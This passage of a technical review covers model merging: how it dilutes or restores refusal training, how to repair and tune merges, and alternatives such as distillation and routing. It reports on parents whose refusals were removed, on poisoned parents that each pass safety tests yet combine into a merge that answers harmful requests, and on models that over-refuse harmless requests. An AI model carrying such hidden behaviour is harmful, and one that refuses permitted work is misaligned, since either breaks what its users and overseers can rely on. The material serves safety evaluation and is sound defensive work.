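*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage to safety training when the parents descend from a pretrained model that had none, which is where dilution should occur. The study merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refuses many harmful requests, with a maths model or a coding model. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, that each model answered. GSM8K tests maths and MBPP tests coding.

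| Model | Harmful answers, maths pair (%) | GSM8K (%) | Harmful answers, coding pair (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Specialist | 42.0 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 59.7 | 17.3 | 47.0 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 14.8 | 47.2 |

Most of the ordinary merges scored between their parents, as expected from dilution. But the maths merges had no practical use, because the instruct model was already better at GSM8K than the specialist and far better than any merge. Only LED-Merging gave fewer harmful answers than the instruct model, by half a point. The instruct model's score of 1.0% on MBPP is probably due to a problem with answer format, so part of the coding gain may come from fixing the format.

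LED-Merging scores each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient on example data. It keeps a parent's change only where the weight matters in both the base model and that parent, then drops changes to any weight selected for more than one parent. In a merge of Mistral-7B instruct and maths models, this cut harmful answers to 16.0%, compared with 55.8% for task arithmetic and 54.8% for the unmerged instruct model. However, the merge lost nearly all of the maths parent's improvement on GSM8K, scoring 50.3%, compared with 50.2% for the instruct model and 75.4% for the maths parent. Without the final step, GSM8K rose to 72.9%, but harmful answers rose to 63.0%.

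A merged model can also look safe because it is too broken to answer at all. For this reason, Ma, Liu and colleagues left out safety scores for some Model Stock merges of 13B models that followed instructions very poorly.

#### Starting from a safety-trained model

In *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues studied merges whose base model already refuses harmful requests. They built 120 merges from three instruction-tuned models, adding either a maths adapter or a public fine-tune with its refusals deliberately removed. They used four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, and tested each merge on 400 harmful requests.

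Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B answered 20% of the harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B 17% and Mistral-7B 48%. Adding the maths adapter never raised the rate for Qwen or Llama, and lowered it to as little as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, though most of that drop was a scoring artefact involving copyright requests. Adding the parent without refusals raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. On Mistral, both parents raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%. The four merging methods gave rates within 3.5 points of one another, so the base model and the parent mattered much more than the method.

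Ma, Shi and colleagues also measured how much of each task vector lies in the directions that change when someone removes a model's refusals. The overlap was about 0.1% for maths and 99% for the parent without refusals. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, deletes the overlapping part before merging. With a coefficient of 0.6, it reduced harmful answers from 46% to 18% on Qwen and from 31% to 18% on Llama, with GSM8K scores within two points of the plain merge. The reduction is less impressive given that deleting 99% of a task vector leaves almost nothing to merge, so the result is close to the original model.

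Low overlap also doesn't guarantee safety. A model that had lost its refusals through ordinary further training had an overlap of only 0.1%, yet merging it into Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%. SubSafe-Merge lowered the rate only to 45%. A harmless instruction-following adapter had a higher overlap, 3.4%, but raised the rate only to 28%. A task vector can interfere with a safety change even when the two are nearly perpendicular, as also happens with other skills.

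These figures come from fixed lists of requests, and a model can pass such a test but fail when someone tries to get around its refusals. In one adversarial test of 50 requests, harmful answers rose from 10% to 28% for a Qwen maths merge and from 6% to 12% for the matching Llama merge. A merge of Gemma-2-9B answered 2% of fixed requests but 60% in a different adversarial test. Unmerged Gemma answered 64% in that test, so the merge had inherited a weakness that the fixed requests did not reveal.

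#### Two kinds of safety training

Safety skills can also interfere with one another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two copies, weighting them equally.

| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
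|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

The plain average contains half of the refusal parent's change but kept 88% of its gain in refusals, so diluting a change does not necessarily reduce refusals in proportion. The merges almost stopped grading, and they refused many more harmless requests than the original model did. The refusal parent was trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times as long in each layer. Where the parents' changes had opposite signs, the refusal parent's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time, which helps explain why TIES favoured that parent.

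Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly after Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on as many examples as the grading parent. Its refusal rate also fell to 58.8%. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so scores near zero suggest that the merged models were refusing or writing something other than a grade, and they may still have been able to tell degrees of harm apart.

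### Vision-language models

Training a language model to use images can weaken its refusals before any merging. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on images and text after filtering out unsafe examples. They then compared two ways of adding safety training.

| Model | Harmful answers, text (%) | Harmful answers, images (%) | Harmless text requests refused (%) |
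|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| After visual training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Visual and safety training together | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Safety training after visual training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

Safety training afterwards nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused almost three-quarters of the harmless requests on a test designed to provoke needless refusals. Its average score on visual tasks also dropped by more than 20 points. Most of that drop came from one test, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or answering in the wrong format.

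Lee, Kim and colleagues then merged this model with a copy fine-tuned on visual conversations, giving the safety-trained copy a weight of 0.4. The merged model gave about as few harmful answers as its safety-trained parent, or fewer, and kept most of the other parent's visual ability. TIES and DARE did slightly worse than the weighted average. As with Gemma, a little under half of the safety change was enough. But they chose the weight using only harmful answers and visual accuracy, so a developer copying the method should also penalise needless refusals.

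### Subtracting toxicity and restoring refusals

Subtracting a toxicity vector, as in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, makes a model less likely to produce abusive text but does not teach it to refuse a politely worded dangerous request. The subtraction may also remove knowledge the model needs to recognise abuse, so a developer should check that the model can still classify or summarise abusive text.

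To restore refusals after fine-tuning, developers can add a *safety vector*, the difference between a model with safety training and a version without it:

s = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + λs

A larger λ restores more refusals but may also damage the new skill or make the model refuse harmless requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between safety and excessive refusal.

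Later methods add less of the vector or add it more selectively. *LSSF* (2026) adds only the vector's main singular directions, and *EnchTable* (2025) adjusts its scale to limit interference with the fine-tuned skill. Djuhera and colleagues merge in safety-trained layers only where a cosine test suggests fine-tuning has moved a layer away from safe behaviour. Restricting the repair to a few directions should protect other skills, but it may miss damage elsewhere, which also happened with SubSafe-Merge.

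*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes a single direction associated with refusal into one layer's weights. On a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4% when the direction came from the original model, but only to 25% when it came from the fine-tuned model. On other harmful requests, one rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8% and another rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

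A simpler approach, which needs no safety data, is to average a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, as in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024). Averaging gives the new task vector a coefficient below 1, which should help if the earlier checkpoint refuses properly. In Ma, Shi and colleagues' results, lowering the coefficient of the parent without refusals from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced Qwen's harmful answers from 46% to 26%, with GSM8K unchanged at 80%. However, that parent had no maths skill to contribute, and a useful specialist would lose some of its effect at the lower coefficient.

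### Averaging to reduce the cost of alignment

Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences can make it worse in other ways, such as by making its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Averaging the trained model with its pretrained original can recover some of the loss, but it also weakens the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such averages for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the pretrained model's share grew, then levelled off near that model's own score, at roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

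The paper argues that any such average is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public, but an average could be more dangerous. A pretrained model may have hazardous knowledge but follow instructions badly, and an average could follow them well while refusing less than the instruct model. A merge can also be less safe than both of its parents. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' Mistral experiment, the parents answered 54.8% and 46.0% of harmful requests, while their TIES merge answered 62.0%.

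Developers can also amplify the weight change from alignment training instead of diluting it. Yang and colleagues describe ExPO, which trains a model on a small amount of preference data and then scales up the resulting weight change. On AlpacaEval 2.0, models trained on 10% or 20% of the data and extended with ExPO matched one trained on all of it. That benchmark measures how much a judge prefers a model's answers, so the result does not show that refusals also improved.

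### Parents from untrusted sources

A downloaded parent may contain behaviour deliberately hidden by its publisher that ordinary use does not reveal. Testing each parent separately is not enough, because *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that deliberately altered parents can each pass safety tests yet produce a merge that gives harmful answers up to 85.4% of the time.

Developers should therefore prefer parents with a known publisher and documented training, record the exact files they merge, and run safety tests on the merge itself. Testing the parents is still worthwhile, because Ma, Shi and colleagues note that questioning a parent directly is a more sensitive test for missing refusals than their weight-overlap measure. If the merge behaves worse than expected, developers can leave out one parent at a time, as Cohere did with Command A, to help find the source. None of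 these checks can prove that a parent has no hidden behaviour, so a parent of unknown origin is a poor choice for a model that handles sensitive data or acts without supervision.

### What to test before release

Safety tests should use the final weights, after any compression or further training, with the chat template and system prompt that users will get. Evaluators should run the same harmful requests on the merge, its base model and every parent to distinguish damage caused by merging from existing weaknesses. They also need harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, since a model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything. They should also test ordinary skills and read some answers to detect a merge that seems safe only because it is broken.

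Testing with a fixed list of requests should be followed by adversarial testing, preferably with more than one method, because Ma, Shi and colleagues' results varied greatly between attacks. Small samples also make the measured rate imprecise. With their 50 requests, a measured rate of 28% is consistent with a true rate from 17% to 42%.

Vision-language models need to be tested on the same requests with and without images. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 model settings, with 10 becoming stricter and 7 looser. Refusal also depends on the form of the answer. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, compared harmful requests for a written answer with matching requests to mark a point or draw a box on an image. Across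 five models, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes, depending on the subject, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close the gap. A merged model that will direct a robot or click on a screen therefore needs refusal tests for those outputs as well as for text.

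## Repairing a poor merge, and when to use another method

Different faults in a merge produce different symptoms, so a quick test can often narrow down the cause. Two checks are worth running on every merge. With all coefficients at 0, the merging script should reproduce the base model's scores, and with one parent's coefficient at 1 and the rest at 0, plain task arithmetic should reproduce that parent's scores. If either check fails, the fault is in the files or the script, and changing the merging method won't help.

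| Symptom | Likely cause | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Broken text, or near-zero scores on everything | Different base models, mismatched tokens or very large coefficients | Run the check above, then halve the coefficients |
| One task at or below chance | A constant answer, swapped labels or a lost skill | Count how often the merge gives each answer |
| One task far below its parent, the others fine | Another parent with a much larger task vector | Compare the vectors' lengths, then leave out the other parents one at a time |
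| All tasks slightly worse | Coefficients too small or too large, or too many parents | Try coefficients 50% lower and 50% higher |
| Repetitive text, or answers that never end | Different chat templates or end-of-text tokens, or large coefficients | Run the same prompts through each parent |
| Fluent answers that misread images | A language backbone that no longer suits the projector | Restore the original backbone, then add the specialist at 0.05 |
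| Special skills intact, general ability worse | Parents that had already lost general ability | Run the general tests on the parents |

*Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) reports a case in which merging reduced performance on one task to about chance. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the parent model scored 65.3% and the base model 52.7%. Six ordinary methods of merging seven language models produced scores between 44.8% and 56.0%. Two methods that keep extra weights for each task scored 64.3% and 66.5%, so the problem was forcing all seven tasks into one set of weights.

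### Repairs that need no training data

The easiest repair is to change the coefficients, though the developer still needs test examples to check the result. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-1.7B, one each for medical diagnosis, banking queries, instruction following and judging usefulness. They merged the copies by task arithmetic, once with each of two standard coefficients, 1 and ¼, and the better merge averaged 64.6. Trying ten shared coefficients raised the best average to 73.7. TIES still averaged only 57.9 after the same search, so a developer who sees no improvement after a few values should try something else.

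Leaving some layers unmerged can help if the damage is concentrated in them. To locate the damage, a developer can restore one parent's original weights in half of the layers and retest that parent's task. If the score recovers, the developer repeats the test within that half, and five rounds can narrow 32 layers to one. If restoring either half helps only a little, the damage is probably spread through the network, and leaving layers unmerged will mainly lose the other parents' skills.

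Dropping a parent gives up more, but it is easy to test. In task arithmetic, the developer subtracts that parent's scaled task vector from the merge. The other coefficients should stay fixed during the test, because re-averaging the remaining parents would also raise their coefficients, for instance from ¼ to ⅓, and the developer couldn't tell which change caused the result.

### Learning better coefficients

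Giving each parent a separate coefficient in each layer allows a finer compromise, but there are too many combinations to try one by one. AdaMerging learns these coefficients by gradient descent on unlabelled examples. It minimises the entropy of the merged model's predictions,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C),

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C possible labels. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06, so the method favours coefficients that make the model confident.

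*Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdaMerging scored 80.2% on the standard eight CLIP tasks with ViT-B/32, compared with 69.2% for task arithmetic. With ViT-L/14, the scores were 90.9% and 84.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from using separate coefficients for each layer. In a nine-task test by Yang, Huang and colleagues, AdaMerging scored 62.2% on ViT-B/32 with one coefficient per parent and 75.7% with one per parent per layer.

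However, a merged model can be confident and wrong. If it confidently gives the same answer to every question, its entropy is already low, so AdaMerging would not repair it. DivMerge instead learns coefficients that bring the merged model's predictions close to those of each parent on that parent's task. With coefficients for each layer, it scored 80.6% in the same test.

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each merge. It builds a batch of merges with different coefficients, keeps the best, and builds the next batch with coefficients close to theirs. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI popularised this approach in 2024. It suits tasks such as coding, where a program either passes its tests or fails, so the score gives no gradient.

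Bayesian optimisation also needs only scores, and uses them to predict which coefficients to try next. In 50 trials, it raised the score of the Qwen3-1.7B task-arithmetic merge from 73.7 to 80.5, a large gain from changing only four coefficients. But the validation data had only 361 examples, 25 of them for one task, so a developer repeating this can expect the best validation score to be partly luck.

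Another repair corrects the merged model's activations. Suppose a hidden unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two parents, and the two activations are uncorrelated. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, and if ten successive layers shrank the signal this much, only 3% would remain. REPAIR, a method that Song and Zheng describe, renormalises the activations to undo such shifts. In its simplest form, the correction is

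h′ = μ̄ + σ̄(h − μ)/σ.

Here μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation in the merged model, measured on a small set of inputs, and μ̄ and σ̄ are the averages of the parents' means and standard deviations. The correction matters most for networks trained from different initializations. If two parents share a base and their activations have a correlation of 0.95, averaging keeps 99% of the standard deviation, which leaves little to correct.

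### Training the merged weights directly

The methods above use data to choose a limited set of coefficients. Yang, Huang and colleagues used the same data to train the merged model's weights by gradient descent. For nine CLIP tasks, they had 26,335 labelled images, a tenth of the original training data. For the four language tasks, they trained a LoRA adapter on the 361 examples. The "best coefficients" column shows the highest test score from several kinds of search, so the comparison favours the coefficients.

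| Model and merging method | One shared coefficient | Best coefficients | Merged weights trained | Base model trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 62.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, TSV-Merge | 78.1 | 78.1 | 83.9 | 78.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 76.7 | 79.6 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, TSV-Merge | 87.5 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, task arithmetic | 73.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 65.0 |
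| Qwen3-1.7B, TSV-Merge | 78.4 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 65.0 |

Across seven models and four merging methods, training the weights beat the best coefficients in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was task arithmetic on Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 69.9 after training and 70.2 with the best coefficients. Even one labelled image per class raised the ViT-B/32 task-arithmetic merge from 62.4% to 68.4%.

Training can overfit when data is even scarcer. With two tasks and 53 classes in total, training did worse than a coefficient search at the smallest data sizes. The nine-task merges also lost their advantage when the researchers cut the number of classes to match, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of tasks. Penalising distance from the starting weights reduced the overfitting.

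Compared with a coefficient search, training on the target tasks had mixed effects on other abilities. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the average maths score from 64.8 to 74.5 and the coding score from 41.7 to 49.8. On Qwen3-0.6B, maths improved but coding fell from 30.7 to 25.7. Training needed somewhat more memory than the search, but for the language models it took less time, because the search had to generate answers for every candidate merge.

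Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic restricts the weights too much. They found that the changes made by training lay almost entirely outside the space of models that coefficients can reach. This is weak evidence by itself, since almost any change to tens of millions of weights lies outside a nine-dimensional space. More persuasively, adding only the part of the change that coefficients could reproduce altered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while adding the whole change raised it by 9 to 20 points.

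#### Is this still merging?

The last column of the table helps answer this. On ViT-B/32, training the unmerged base model on the same images came within two points of training the task-arithmetic merge. A developer with those images could almost do without the parents, so training the merge is closer to ordinary multi-task training from a good starting point. On Qwen3-1.7B, the trained merge beat the trained base by more than 16 points. Training used only 361 examples, so most of the merge's ability must have come from the parents.

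Yang, Huang and colleagues defend the role of merging by noting that better merges generally led to better models after training. A result on the larger CLIP model supports this: TSV-Merge, without using any of the labelled images, scored 87.3%, more than either the trained base or the trained task-arithmetic merge. It is fairest to call the combined method merging followed by fine-tuning, as in Cohere's Command A, and to judge it against a base model trained on the same data. Another useful comparison, missing here, would be joint training on the roughly 237,000 images that the parent models learned from.

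### Training parents that merge well

Developers who control the parents' training can prevent some failures. Besides using low learning rates and earlier checkpoints, they can fine-tune in the linear approximation described earlier, which reduces interference but can weaken the parents. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning looks for weights that tolerate small changes, by minimising the worst loss within a distance ρ:

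minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At each training step, the usual algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It may help with merging because adding another parent's task vector also changes the weights, though the change is much larger and less random than those the method normally guards against.

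A simpler approach is to train each task's classifier first, which greatly improved the CLIP merges described earlier. Georgakilas and colleagues found that it also worked on DINOv2 and on Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on six tasks that test whether one text follows from another. In the table, "first" marks parents trained this way, and "ordinary" marks ordinary parents.

| Model and tasks | Classifiers only | Task arithmetic, ordinary | Task arithmetic, first | TSV-Merge, ordinary | TSV-Merge, first |
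|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 87.9 | 73.7 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| DINOv2, 20 tasks | 87.2 | 33.1 | 87.2 | 63.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 6 tasks | 78.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 |

On Llama, the parents' average score fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.9%, while the task-arithmetic merge gained almost 20 points. Freezing the classifier during fine-tuning also helped, raising the score of a Llama merge made by plain averaging from 83.2% to 86.5%.

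The extra stage does not have to increase total computation. On ViT-B/32, training a classifier took about a seventh as much computation as fine-tuning, and shortening the fine-tuning to compensate lowered the 20-task TSV-Merge score by less than half a point. Developers can also retrain parents one at a time, since merges improved steadily as classifier-first parents replaced ordinary ones.

#### What the classifier-only baseline implies

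The "classifiers only" baseline, which beat the 20-task CLIP merges earlier, also beats the merges of ordinary parents shown here for DINOv2 and Llama. Even with classifier-first parents, TSV-Merge scores only 2.0 points above the baseline on CLIP and 1.6 on DINOv2. Task arithmetic on DINOv2 has the same average as the baseline, 87.20%. The validation search may well have chosen a coefficient of zero, which would leave the base model unchanged.

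Much of the accuracy reported on these image suites may therefore come from the base model's existing features rather than from combining the parents' skills. The baseline does badly on handwritten Japanese characters and house numbers because the network itself has to learn new features for them. The baseline also falls short on Llama, where the best merges beat it by more than 10 points, so merging contributed much more there.

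The comparison cannot fully separate the two contributions, because ordinary and classifier-first parents have different classifiers. A cleaner test would train new classifiers on a merge of ordinary parents and compare them with classifiers trained on the base. Models that generate text have no separate classifier to train, so the nearest equivalent is the base model with a carefully written prompt and a few worked examples. This is worth testing before building a merge.

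### Choosing between merging and its alternatives

The table assumes that suitable parents already exist. A "pass" means running the network once over the input.

| Option | Data needed | Extra training | What to store | Passes per request | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Test examples | None | One model | 1 | Training data is unavailable, or parents change often |
| Joint training | Training data for all tasks | One large run | One model | 1 | The data is available and the tasks are stable |
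| Distillation | Unlabelled inputs for all tasks | One run | One model | 1 | Merging loses too much and labels are scarce |
| Ensemble | None, or some to set weights | None, or little | Every parent | One per parent | Accuracy matters more than serving cost |
| Adapters with a router | Examples from all tasks | A router | Base, adapters and router | About 1 | Requests vary and arrive without a task label |
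| Correction for each task | None | None | One model and small corrections | 1 | Each request comes with a known task |

#### Joint training

Joint training usually retains more skill than merging, as it did in MergeBench and the PaLM-2 study, but merging can match it on closely related tasks. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026) merged two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one for writing code and one for summarising it, and found the merged model competitive with, or better than, a model trained on both datasets.

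How much time merging saves depends on what has already been trained and how much testing the merge needs. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a small text encoder, building a merge took seconds and testing it took about a minute. Testing all 156 candidate merges therefore took over two and a half hours, while a joint training run took less than 30 minutes. Merging would have been faster with only a few candidates, or for a large model whose training takes days.

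Merging has a clearer advantage when one part of a system changes often. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) compares merges of single-language models with training on five languages together. When the data for one language changes, a developer who merges needs to retrain only that language's model, while one who trains jointly has to start again with all five languages. Song and Zheng say this approach reduces both training and maintenance costs.

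#### Ensembles, distillation and routing

The broadest direct comparison is by Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*. They used LoRA adapters for Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and measured the average loss on 256 tasks without identifying the task to the model. To limit computation, they mostly combined ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of related tasks.

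A trained router had the lowest loss, followed by an ensemble with learned weights, a single model distilled from that ensemble, and a plain ensemble. Merges did worse than all of these, even with learned coefficients. One adapter trained on all 256 tasks did worse than even the plain merge, which is the reverse of the PaLM-2 result. The ten merged adapters had been trained jointly on groups of tasks, so the merge already had some of the benefits of joint training.

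The router sets each adapter's coefficients separately for each input and layer, then runs the combined network once. It performed nearly as well as choosing the right adapter with the task known in advance. But a router can be larger than any one of the adapters it controls. For a square layer with d inputs, a linear router over ten adapters has 10d parameters, while a rank-4 adapter has 8d. Fewer adapters may be enough, since 150 of the 256 original single-task adapters could match the validation loss of the full set.

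Distillation trains one model to imitate the others' outputs, so it avoids both the router and the ensemble's repeated passes. Lotfi and colleagues trained the ensemble's weights first, which roughly doubled the amount of optimisation needed. A merged model can also be trained this way. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained the nine-task CLIP merge to match the original models' predictions on 1,000 unlabelled images per task. With ViT-B/32, it scored 82.4%, compared with 80.5% from training on 26,335 labelled images. However, the unlabelled images came from the test set, which gave distillation an unfair advantage.

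On ViT-L/14, distillation reached 88.3%, but DivMerge scored 89.9% by learning only the coefficients for each layer. A developer with unlabelled inputs should therefore try learning coefficients from the parents' predictions before training all the weights.

#### A small correction for each task

If the task for each request is known, the system can load a correction for that task before answering. Guo and colleagues compared several such methods with ordinary merges. The first column of figures gives the extra memory per task as a share of one full model. The last two rows show their own method, DTS, at its smallest setting.

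| Method | Extra memory per task (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | RoBERTa, 8 tasks | Qwen-14B, 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| TIES | 0 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Twin-Merging, with a router | 100 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 70.4 |
| EMR-Merging | 15.6 | 88.2 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| T-Switch | 6.3 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| DTS from the base model | about 1 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
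| DTS from a merge | about 1 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Separate parents | – | 90.7 | 85.6 | 72.1 |

DTS (decomposition, thresholding and scaling) keeps the strongest singular patterns of each task matrix and stores their vectors in two bits per entry. One bit records the entry's sign, and the other records whether it is large or small compared with other entries of the same sign. This sorts the entries into four groups, and DTS replaces each entry with its group's average. For example, the positive entries 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.15.

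With about 1% extra memory per task, DTS scored within a point of the separate parents on all three models. But the version that starts from the base model only adds back one parent's compressed task vector, so it does no merging. Starting from a merge instead raised the average by at most 0.2 points. When the task is known, compressing the parents therefore works far better than merging them.

Switching tasks took about 70 milliseconds on Qwen-14B, so a server handling mixed requests would need to group them by task or keep several reconstructed models in memory. Task-specific corrections can also work poorly on new tasks. On two image tasks that no parent had learned, six earlier methods of this kind averaged between 39% and 49%, while TIES scored 54%. DTS reached about 55% by mixing corrections according to how similar the tasks' label names were.

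Compression helps most when fine-tuning has changed all of the parent models' weights. LoRA adapters are often already about as small as the compressed versions, so a developer who has them can store the originals. If each request needs only one known skill, loading the adapter for that skill avoids interference altogether.
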